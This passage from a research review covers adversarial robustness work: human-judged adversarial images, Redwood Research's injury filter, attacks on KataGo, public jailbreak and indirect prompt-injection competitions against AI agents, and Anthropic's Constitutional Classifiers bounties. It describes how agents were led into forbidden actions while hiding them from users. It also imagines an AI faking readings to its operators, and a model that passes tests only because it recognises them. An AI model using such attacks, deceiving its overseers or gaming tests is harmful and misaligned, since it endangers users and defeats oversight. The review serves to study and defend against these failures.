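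The full contest appears never to have opened. After the December 2019 entry, the organizers wrote that they were checking it and preparing to launch the contest, and the project's page still carried that notice in late 2025. The code that Brown and colleagues released last changed on 17 September 2020. The organizers never announced the size of the prize.

### Attacks that people did judge

Other researchers did collect human judgments on unrestricted attacks. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) trained an image generator to draw a requested digit, such as a 4. They then searched its possible drawings for ones that a classifier mislabelled. Five crowd workers labelled each drawing, or clicked "N/A" if it did not look like a digit, and the majority vote determined its label.

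The stronger of two certified classifiers had a certificate for 94.2% of test digits at an L-infinity distance of 0.1, so no attack within that distance could succeed on more than 5.8% of them. Song and colleagues generated 10,000 drawings that this classifier misclassified, and people identified 88.8% of them as the intended digit. The researchers point out that the certificate is still valid because the drawings did not have to be close to any test image.

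But the 88.8% is the share of misread drawings that people accepted, not the share of digits on which an attacker could succeed, so it is not comparable with the 5.8%. People accepted only 57.3% of the supposed 1s, which suggests that the classifier was sometimes right to see something else. Song and colleagues also counted any wrong label as an error, however unsure the classifier was, and the classifier could not abstain. Under the contest's rules, some of these errors might have been harmless abstentions.

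Drawings aimed at one network often failed against others. A set made to fool an uncertified network lowered the certified classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 84.3%, or to 63% when the researchers also added noise. This supports the contest's rule that attackers should be given the model itself.

A majority vote works well for estimating an average but would be risky in a contest where one image decides the result. On ordinary handwritten digits, the majority of the crowd workers agreed with the recorded label 99.6% of the time. The bird-or-bicycle rules let each team submit up to ten images a day, or 900 in 90 days. If the judges mislabelled 0.4% of those, a single team would get three or four false verdicts, any of which could defeat a perfect defence. Requiring unanimity and allowing appeals make such errors less likely.

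*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest held that year by a group led by the Chinese company Alibaba and Tsinghua University. Only attackers competed. About a hundred teams made 3,007 submissions, altering photographs supplied by the organizers so that image classifiers would misclassify them, with no fixed limit on the size of a change.

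Software scored the first two stages by combining the attack's success rate with measures of how natural the pictures looked and how closely they resembled the originals. Without a measure of resemblance, contestants could have submitted unrelated pictures found online. In the final stage, the organizers ran the finalists' programs on 5,000 new photographs and showed each successful result, next to its original, to five people. A majority decided whether the picture still had the same meaning, and their average rating of its quality determined how many points it earned.

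The winners scored 2,210 out of a possible 5,000. Their method looked for the smallest L-infinity change that would fool a set of stand-in models, trying limits from 4/255 to 64/255. The competition was intended to move beyond small pixel changes, but its scoring still favored them, because judges who compare a picture with its original will mark down any visible change. The bird-or-bicycle judges would have seen only the attacker's image, so an attacker would have gained nothing by staying close to an existing photograph.

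The scoring also rewarded attacks that work on many photographs. A method that fooled a model on just five of the 5,000 would have come last, although one such image would have broken a defence in the 2018 contest. The 2021 results therefore rank attack methods but can't establish that any model is safe.

### What 90 unbroken days would have shown

If no attack had succeeded in ninety days, that would have shown only that the people who tried did not find one, and how hard they tried would have depended on the prize.

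The number of submissions would not have shown how hard attackers had tried, because they had the model and could test millions of pictures on their own computers, then send in only those that worked. The limit of ten submissions a day saved the judges' time without restricting this search. Because attackers choose their pictures, nobody could have used the rule of three to derive a failure rate from 90 days without a successful attack.

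It would also have been impossible to search every possible image. Brown and colleagues estimated what share of all possible images lies within an L-infinity distance of 16/255 of some ImageNet test photograph. They give an upper limit of one in 10⁴⁴⁹⁴, but their formula works out at about one in 10⁴⁷³⁵⁴. Almost all possible images are meaningless noise that no judge would accept, so although both numbers make research on small changes look extremely narrow, they are little help in estimating how many useful pictures an attacker has to choose from.

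Surviving the contest would still have been better evidence of robustness than most defences have. Developers usually test their own defences, but here outsiders would have had complete access and a financial reason to break the defence. The organizers also planned to publish each week's attacks. A new defence had to withstand all the earlier attacks before it could enter, and then survive 90 days of new ones to win.

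The result would have applied to one model and one question about large, fully visible objects. It would have been a good reason to try the winning method on a harder problem, such as detecting pedestrians. A car maker would have needed a new contest, with judges who accept images of distant and partly hidden people, and someone could still have found a new attack after the 90 days ended.

### Easy questions in 2026

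Current models still make errors on questions that people find easy, even when nobody is attacking them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on 544 such questions, many of them about pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The exam measures consistency, so its strictest score requires a model to answer all four variants in a family correctly on each of four tries.

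The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged only 85.8% on the strict score, which requires all 16 answers to a question to be right. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the strict score. If its errors had been scattered at random, its strict score would have been only about 70% (0.978¹⁶). It did better because its errors were concentrated in about 2% of the questions, or roughly 11 of the 544, which it got wrong on nearly every try. Such repeatable failures are useful to an attacker. In most of the other models, a larger share of the errors appeared on some tries but not others.

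Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions in advance and kept only those that had made at least one of several earlier models fail, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be for everyday questions. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, so nobody had searched for those models' specific weaknesses. An attacker who did could presumably find more.

To check that the questions were easy, four people answered one question from each family, and the researchers kept the family only if at least three were right, a looser rule than the unanimity required for birds and bicycles. Working without a calculator or other tools, individual people answered 90.8% of the remaining questions correctly. All four were right in 86 of the 136 families, and limiting the exam to those 86 made little difference to the models' results, so people's occasional mistakes do not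 explain the models' inconsistency.

The exam also treats abstention differently, counting a refusal as a failure. This made little difference to most scores, since models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of wrong responses. They expressed doubt or offered alternatives more often, in 39% of failed cases for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Most wrong answers therefore came with no warning to the user, the kind of error the 2018 contest aimed to eliminate. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often models hedged when they were right, so it is unclear whether users could treat hedging as a sign of error.

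Visual errors caused 73% of the wrong answers, most often misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. More time to reason helped much less with these errors than with text. It raised the strict score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Telling a bird from a bicycle is easier than most of these tasks, so the exam does not show how a current model would do in the 2018 contest.

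Google DeepMind launched the exam with a three-week public hackathon. The hackathon offers $50,000 in prizes to people who find simple tasks that the best models still get wrong, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Like the contest the 2018 organizers had planned, it pays the public to find errors, but it offers no prize for a model that withstands the search.

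## Redwood Research's injury filter

The organizers of the bird-or-bicycle contest wanted outsiders to attack finished models. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who co-wrote their proposal, had earlier argued for attacking models during training so that they can learn from their failures. *Learning with Catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) discusses how to prevent failures that must not happen even once. Ordinary training gives little protection against these failures because a model may not encounter the situations that cause them until it is in use.

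Christiano assumes that developers have a reliable test for failure during training, such as a person reading a record of what the model observed and did, then deciding whether it was catastrophic. Nobody has time to review every action once the model is in use. But the test also works on invented situations, so the model can make its worst mistakes in simulation. With unlimited computing power, developers could try every possible situation, train the model on each catastrophe they found, and repeat until none were left.

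That search would take far too long, so Christiano proposed replacing it with an adversary, a person or program that tries to construct a situation in which the model fails. The adversary gets a fixed number of attempts. If one succeeds, the model trains on that case and the count restarts. If they all fail, the model goes into use. Researchers call this adversarial training. It prevents catastrophes only if the adversary can find any failure that the real world would produce, and Christiano did not expect the method to be enough on its own.

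### Stories in which nobody gets hurt

Christiano also suggested the project that became the first sustained attempt to get close to zero failures on a task that only people can judge. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, began it in August 2021, and Ziegler, Nix and colleagues reported the results in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). Their system reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth, in which no character may be injured. In an early description of the project, Redwood Research said it wanted a model that "never" writes an injury, but was unsure how literally to take the word.

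For Ziegler and colleagues, high-stakes reliability means that a model avoids catastrophic failures and still does its job, so it requires both a definition of catastrophic failure and a measure of ordinary performance. They assume that people can carefully check tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not the hundreds of millions that a system might produce in use.

Redwood Research chose a failure that people have to judge, although it could have chosen one that a program can detect. In the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Daniel Filan that developers will eventually have to deal with failures that nobody can define formally, and that an automatic test would tempt researchers to use far more checks than would be feasible in reality.

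Under the written definition, a sentence is injurious if, on the most natural reading, it introduces a new injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, or reveals that an earlier injury was worse than it seemed. Illness, death and injuries to animals count, but damage to robots and skeletons does not. The people applying the rules had to ask how to treat vampires and the Terminator.

The system has two language models, a generator that writes the sentence and a smaller classifier that scores how likely the sentence is to be injurious. If the score is above a threshold, the system rejects the sentence and the generator tries again, up to 100 times. Attackers could write both the opening and the final sentence, including sentences that the generator would hardly ever produce. Ziegler told Filan that allowing this prepares for a future generator that deliberately tries to get something past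 the filter.

### Three rounds of attacks

The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 snippets, each with three sentences from a story and a fourth from the generator. Because injuries are rare in ordinary fan fiction, the researchers selected snippets likely to contain them, such as those with "sliced" and "sword" but not "bread". They then attacked the classifier in three rounds and added the resulting examples to its training data.

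In the first round, contractors wrote snippets from scratch on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet that scored below 5% if they believed it was injurious. Next, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' successful snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. In the last round, contractors edited existing injurious snippets using two tools. One highlighted the words that most influenced the score, and the other suggested replacements that would lower it.

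| Training data | Snippets | Judged injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Stories selected for likely injuries | 166,210 | 10% |
| Written from scratch | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Edited with tools | 4,904 | 62% |

More than 100 people labelled snippets, but 25 of them did over 95% of the labelling. In training, the researchers treated "unsure" as injurious. For the final tests, two people labelled each snippet and a more trusted person settled any disagreement. The two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary snippets and 10.2% of those written by attackers. A mix-up with a supplier had removed the "unsure" option from these tests, so many doubtful cases ended up labelled "injurious".

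### A very strict threshold

During the attack rounds, a score below 5% counted as fooling the classifier. Ziegler and colleagues lowered the threshold to about 0.2% for the final system. They asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered sentences, then chose the lowest threshold that hardly affected quality. People preferred the final system's sentences 49.4% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

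At the strict threshold, the filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. This has little effect on quality in fiction, because the generator can write another sentence that is just as good. In the interview, Ziegler expected a greater loss of quality in tasks with fewer good answers.

The researchers then tested four classifiers on 100,033 new, unselected snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious. The original classifier missed two of these, and the versions trained on one, two and three rounds of attacks missed three, two and two respectively. The miss rate was already this low before any adversarial training, so it came mainly from the strict threshold.

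Two misses in 2,447 injurious examples is a rate of 0.08%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.01% to 0.30%. The chance of seeing two or more misses is 2.5% at the lower end, as is the chance of seeing two or fewer at the upper end. Adversarial training could have cut the true miss rate to a fifth, or doubled it, without this test showing a clear difference. By the rule of three, the researchers would have needed about 300,000 injurious examples without a miss to show that the rate was below 0.001%. They would have had to label about 12 million ordinary snippets to find that many.

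Labelling errors make such small rates even harder to measure. The two labellers disagreed on 391 ordinary snippets. If half of these contained real injuries that one person had overlooked, and the labellers' errors were independent, both would have overlooked about four more. If the filter accepted any of those four, the test did not count them as misses. The definition of injury also leaves some cases unclear. One of the final classifier's two misses was a remark that a character "didn't look so good" the last time they met, and the researchers noted that he might just have been drunk.

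Most ordinary sentences contain no injury, so the failure rate per sentence was much lower than the miss rate. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that the final system would produce about 22 injurious sentences per million, compared with 30 for the original classifier, a difference they consider too small to be meaningful. To keep the chance of a failure in a million uses below 1%, the rate would have to be about 2,000 times lower.

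### How long a failure takes to find

The researchers also measured how long contractors took to find a sentence that fooled the classifier at its strict threshold. The table gives averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the editing tools | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tools | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

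This measure is useful when failures on ordinary text are too rare to count. It showed a clear improvement where the test on ordinary snippets had shown none. But at 26 minutes per failure, one contractor could still find about 90 failures in a 40-hour week. The time per failure would have to double about 12 more times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

The time also depends on the attackers and their equipment. Before the training, contractors without tools took 20 minutes to find a failure. Afterwards, contractors with tools took 26, so better tools cancelled most of the improvement. If attackers find nothing, the time they spent is only a lower limit on how long a failure takes to find. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes treating a red team as a random process that produces inputs, then trying to estimate its small chance of finding a catastrophe,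 even if it has never found one.

### The researchers' own reassessment

In September 2022, Redwood Research published a much harsher view of its results in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The researchers wrote that they had fallen well short of their target and that their first announcement had been too positive.

After the paper came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the editing tools and produced a sentence in which a man's "eyes exploded, and he died instantly", followed by some unrelated words about patrol boats. The classifier scored it at 0.10%, low enough to pass. The paper's appendix contains a close variant, in which the man's heart explodes, that took a researcher about an hour to find. Neither is a borderline case, since both clearly describe a severe injury.

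Most of the contractors' examples were borderline. In one, a character says somebody "made it look so damned easy yesterday", which implies that a throat was cut the day before. The contractors had been told to get the score as low as possible while keeping the sentence injurious, and the easiest way to do that was to stay close to the edge of the definition. The classifier therefore had little training on blatant injuries written to fool it. When one of the researchers rated small samples of the contractors' examples, those that fooled later classifiers seemed somewhat milder than those that fooled earlier ones. This may partly reflect what the contractors were looking for, although it had looked like a sign of progress.

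The team also suspected that much of the improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the contractors' style. They had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tools, so contractors could reuse the same simple tricks. A classifier that learns to catch those tricks will take longer to fool with them without getting better at recognizing injuries. More frequent updates would have forced the contractors to find new approaches.

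A follow-up check supports this suspicion. With the threshold set at 50%, the classifier labeled more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-edited snippets harmless, although most snippets of this kind were injurious. It had apparently learned to score them above a threshold of 0.2%, but not to recognize them as injurious. The researchers blamed the small size of their models, which could not learn much from about 6,000 examples.

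### Catastrophes that require competence

The team concluded that it had chosen the wrong kind of failure to study. The filter fails whenever the classifier doesn't recognize that a sentence describes an injury, and there are countless ways to describe one. A larger model would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, but that improvement would reveal little about whether training can stop a capable model from doing harm it can reliably recognize.

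The catastrophes that most worry Redwood require a skilled AI system. For example, a system might break into the data centre where it runs and send its operators false readings so that nothing looks wrong. This would take a long series of specific actions, and the system could avoid the catastrophe by not taking them. Redwood therefore expects such behaviour to be easier to eliminate than misunderstandings, provided that the training rewards the right things.

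To study this with stories, the researchers suggested counting only vividly described injuries and training the generator to avoid them, without a separate filter. A very weak generator would almost never produce a vivid injury by chance. A generator that could produce one would have to know something about how people describe injuries, so it should also be able to learn to avoid describing them.

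In the interview, Ziegler also suggested defining the catastrophe narrowly but training the model to avoid a wider range of behaviour. Ambiguous sentences would then fall in a safety margin, and the final test would count only clear failures. This would have removed many of the disputed labels, but not the exploding-eyes example.

The proposal doesn't cover catastrophes caused by incompetence, such as a car's vision system overlooking a pedestrian, though these are just as bad. The proposal also doesn't explain how to show that a capable model has learned to avoid catastrophic behavior. A model that behaved well only because it recognized the tests would still pass them, much as the classifier seems to have learned the contractors' style.

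### Go, where the rules decide

After the reassessment, Redwood moved to simpler tasks that a program could check, to get faster feedback than human labellers could give. If human judgement had been the main obstacle, adversarial training should work much better on such tasks. Go programs are a good comparison because the rules determine who wins, a practice game requires only computing time, and the attacker may play any legal move.

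Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network about any position but had no access to its weights.

Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (without looking ahead). It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Human players would normally remove the adversary's doomed stones before counting, which would give KataGo the win. So even in Go, the formal test for failure can give a different result from human judgment.

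The researchers then blocked early passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they repeated the training against the patched program, the new adversary found a more serious weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a measure of how much the program searches before each move. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even at 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

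The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues don't count every loss as a successful attack, because a program that beat KataGo by playing better Go would show only that KataGo isn't perfect. A loss to a player that amateurs can beat reveals a specific weakness.

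In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with such rings to start 0.08% of its training games. The existing adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two other defences. One alternated between training the adversary and training KataGo for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design was causing the problem. The table gives the attackers' win rates, with the defended program's visits per move in brackets.

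| Defended program | Existing attack | New or retrained attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| The same with more training, December 2023 | – | 65% (4,096) |
| The same with more training, May 2024 | – | 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | under 5% (256) | 81% (512), 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

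Each defence worked against the attacks it was trained on, but none withstood new ones. Most of the new attacks still used a ring. They differed in details such as the ring's size or the shape of the stones inside it, which hardly matter to a person defending against them. Another adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, using a different trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

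The defences did make attacks harder. The two results in the table for the program after nine rounds came from different adversaries. The one that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Its training had taken less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program. Training the one that won 42% at 65,536 visits had taken 26%. These shares of computing, like Redwood's minutes per failure, measure the effort an attack takes, and they also suggest that attacking takes less computing than defending. Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might eventually make attacks on KataGo require too much computing to be practical.

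Human judgement made Redwood's project slow and expensive and its results less precise, but it probably wasn't the main obstacle. The Go researchers had an exact test for failure and could play as many games as their computers allowed, yet their defences still failed against new variations of a known attack. Greater capability wasn't enough either, since KataGo plays far better than any person. KataGo's failures, like the injury classifier's, are misunderstandings, so they don't test Redwood's hope that a capable model can learn not to do harm it understands.

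A Go program may also be harder to defend than a story filter in one respect. The filter can reject anything doubtful and have another sentence generated, but a Go program has to make a move, and one blunder can lose the game. A Go program that could decline to play in unfamiliar positions might do better.

Finding attacks took most of the computing, since testing for failure took almost none. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defended programs. Tseng and colleagues suggest developing ways to find many different attacks with less computing, or training programs against a varied group of opponents instead of copies of themselves.

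## Public red-teaming competitions for AI models and agents

Redwood Research paid contractors to attack one filter. Two later competitions invited the public to attack leading commercial language models running as agents, meaning they could use software tools such as calendars, databases and web browsers. Attackers could write whatever they liked, and the competitions used programs, language models and sometimes people to determine whether an attack had worked.

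### Two competitions

The company Gray Swan AI ran the first competition in March and April 2025. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and several AI developers. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, describe 44 behaviours they wrote by hand, each with a simulated agent, a set of tools and criteria for success. In one, an assistant for a medical practice must not reveal another patient's records. In another, a calendar assistant must not delete a whole year of events. Participants could write to the agent directly or use indirect prompt injection, which means planting text in something the agent would read, such as a web page. The prizes totalled $171,800.

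For some behaviours, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. For others, three language models voted on whether the attack had succeeded. Some behaviours required both tests. Participants could appeal a rejection to a stronger model a limited number of times a day, and then to a person at UK AISI. Only attackers could appeal, so the process could correct wrongly rejected attacks but not wrongly accepted ones. The bird-or-bicycle contest had planned to let defenders appeal instead.

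Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times and produced more than 62,000 policy violations. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest success rates. More capable models were not consistently safer. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but differed substantially in robustness. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions on average, compared with 5.7% for direct ones.

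*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Gray Swan's second competition, which allowed only indirect attacks. The attacker controlled part of one document, message or web page, could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to make the agent take. In most scenarios, an attack fully succeeded only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid the attack from its user.

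Gray Swan designed the 41 scenarios with UK AISI and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. A program checked the agent's actions, and a language model scored its final reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion, with 7 as the threshold for success. Thirty-two of the scenarios used both tests. Dziemian and colleagues do not describe any appeals.

In this competition, 464 people produced 8,648 successful attacks in 271,588 chats with 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with attacks succeeding in 0.5% of chats, followed by two other Claude models at 1.0% and 1.3%. OpenAI's models also did well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, at 8.5%. Anthropic had proposed the competition, but participants saw only anonymous model names, so they could not have deliberately spared its models.

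### The same data, different success rates

Both competitions can look reassuring or alarming, depending on what the successes are divided by.

| Success rate | 2025 competition | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt, all models together | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Per session (2025) or per attack submitted for judging (2026) | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| Per behaviour, most robust model | 100% | 35% |
| Per behaviour, least robust model | 100% | 100% |

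The two figures in the second row are similar only by coincidence. In 2026, participants could read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit the attack, and they submitted about a quarter of their chats. Dziemian and colleagues count the unsubmitted chats as failures. In the last two rows, a behaviour counts as broken if at least one attack on that model succeeded.

These rates diverged widely for Claude Opus 4.5. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 chats, but these roughly 60 successes covered 13 of the 37 behaviours in the main rounds. If the successes had been spread randomly across behaviours, they would have covered about 30, so some behaviours must have been much easier to produce, or attackers must have concentrated on them.

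The success rate per attempt is useful for comparing models that faced similar attackers. It falls when beginners make many hopeless attempts, even though the model is no safer. The success rate per behaviour is a better measure for catastrophic behaviour, since one success is enough. But it can only rise as people keep trying, so a model that few people attack will look good.

The success rate of nearly 100% within ten tries, reported in 2025, comes from a test separate from the competition. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 attacks that had already worked and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. The models failed on 20% to 60% of behaviours with one attack per behaviour, and most failed on nearly all behaviours with ten. These results show how vulnerable a model is to someone who already has a collection of proven attacks. A participant starting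 from nothing would have done worse. At the average success rate of 3.4% per attempt, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once only 30% of the time, though 100 attempts would do so 97% of the time.

Replaying attacks can also change the ranking. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL was the most vulnerable model, with 53% succeeding, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the least vulnerable, at 2.5%. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, but none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5. Robust models often resisted an attack that had worked on them before, so a single success does not show that an attack is reliable.

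Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to a single attack, because real attackers usually know less about the conversation. This is a good reason to expect lower rates in practice, but it doesn't establish a bound. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and a more skilled group could have done better. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas, but the count excluded only exact duplicates, so some later successes were probably variations on earlier ones.

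### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The organizers of the 2026 competition asked developers to switch off any additional filters, so its results apply to the models alone. Anthropic has tested a model behind strong filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two, one that checks prompts and another that checks answers as the model writes them. Both were trained on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

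Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part over two months. The researchers supplied ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten. A language model compared each answer with answers from a model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as well. For most of the programme, participants could see which of their answers had passed and submit a second attempt.

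None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). One report had seemed to succeed, but only because a programming error let text through after the filter had flagged it, and such an error would be just as useful to a real attacker.

No one found a universal jailbreak, but for each of the ten questions, at least four reports contained an answer that passed. The software developer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose the stricter target because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6%.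 This calculation probably overstates the protection, because an attacker can retry failed steps, combine several jailbreaks or already know some of the answers. Sharma and colleagues present a similar calculation as an illustration.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it impractical for most uses. An improved version with a different constitution increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

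The lack of discoveries against the prototype doesn't show that it was harder to break than the system in the public demonstration. The rule of three also works for hours if discoveries come at a constant average rate. Under that assumption, finding none in 4,720 hours puts the rate below about one per 1,600 hours, at 95% confidence. The public demonstration produced one in 3,700 hours. At that rate, a search of 4,720 hours would still find nothing 28% of the time. The constant rate is a crude assumption, because attackers differ in skill and learn as they go. The two tests also used different questions, which limits the comparison.

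### Later versions

Anthropic moved its invited testers to a new programme for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems. Attackers had learned to evade filters that read prompts and answers separately, so the newer filters read each answer together with its prompt. The last two systems save computing by sending only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive filter. In the table, a "high-risk" attack gets sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of eight questions, and a universal jailbreak gets them to all eight.

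| System | Queries by attackers | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter for both | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The final version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used far less computing. It also had the lowest rate of high-risk attacks, 0.005 per thousand queries compared with 0.019 for the oldest system. However, it received fewer queries, 198,000. At the oldest system's rate, that many queries would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Combining the last three systems, which had eight high-risk attacks in 993,000 queries, gives stronger evidence that the newer designs are better.

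### When nobody finds a failure

A successful attack proves that a failure exists, provided the judge was right, but a search that finds nothing may only have been too weak. For example, nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage filter in 569,000 queries, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

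Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers had not yet found a universal jailbreak for the final version in more than 1,700 hours of testing. If universal jailbreaks were as easy to find as they were in the public demonstration, a search of that length would find none about 63% of the time. UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks for a deployed version of Anthropic's classifiers and for OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5.

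These classifiers still come closest to being a defence that has survived a long search. Attackers could submit almost anything, knew the general design in the first programme and had a financial reason to succeed. They also had advantages that a real attacker would lack. In the demonstration, they learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in ordinary use it could investigate suspicious accounts and update the filters. However, a government or a well-funded group could search for much longer than a few thousand hours.

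### Reporting the effort

A red-teaming result is easier to interpret alongside a measure of participants' effort, but the available measures are all imperfect. Estimates of hours spent rely partly on participants' own reports, and Sharma and colleagues warn that their estimate may be too high. Query counts give careful and careless attempts equal weight.

Time to discovery can also mislead when it counts only the hours of the person who succeeded. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one high-risk attack on their final version took 30 hours to find, but all the participants together spent about 1,736 hours. The total is a better guide to the effort behind each success.

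Automated attacks allow a more exact measure of effort. Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models by counting the arithmetic operations used to run the target model, any model that helps write the attack, and the judge. They plot the share of harmful requests that have succeeded against the average computing spent, for up to ten attempts per request. One summary figure is the computing needed to reach 50% success.

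This measure can distinguish between attacks that have the same success rate. On one model without safety training, three kinds of attack all reached 100% success within ten attempts. An attack using ready-made templates needed 9.2 trillion operations to reach 50%, while one using the model's internal calculations needed 59.3 trillion. The measure also showed that safety training can have mixed effects. A safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B took slightly more computing to break with templates than the original, but the attack using internal calculations succeeded on 67% of requests, up from 36% before the training.

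A model can take more computing to attack without being better at resisting attacks. The attack that uses a model's internal calculations needed 20 times as much computing on the largest Qwen2.5 model in the study as on the smallest. The largest model is about 15 times the size, and each step of the attack takes proportionally more computing, so most of the increase comes from running a bigger model. Attackers can avoid some of this computing by preparing attacks on a small model and reusing them on a larger one, which worked on 15% of requests in one test.

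All these attacks also take very little computation. A full run of the most compute-intensive one took at most about ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or three minutes per request. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only small open models, with up to eight billion parameters, and did not adapt their attacks to any defence. Their method could be used on stronger systems, but counting arithmetic operations does not measure the human ingenuity that went into the bounty programmes.

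The effort needed to find an attack is also a poor measure of the effort needed to reuse it. In the 2026 competition, one attack template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only minor changes. If someone published a jailbreak that took 1,700 hours to find, someone else could copy it in minutes, and it would keep working until the developer noticed and fixed the weakness.

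## How reliable are the judges of successful attacks?

The competitions and bounty programmes relied largely on language models to decide whether an attack had worked. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only 13 used human annotators. Five papers gave their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the rest borrowed a definition from earlier work or let the judge decide what counted as harm.

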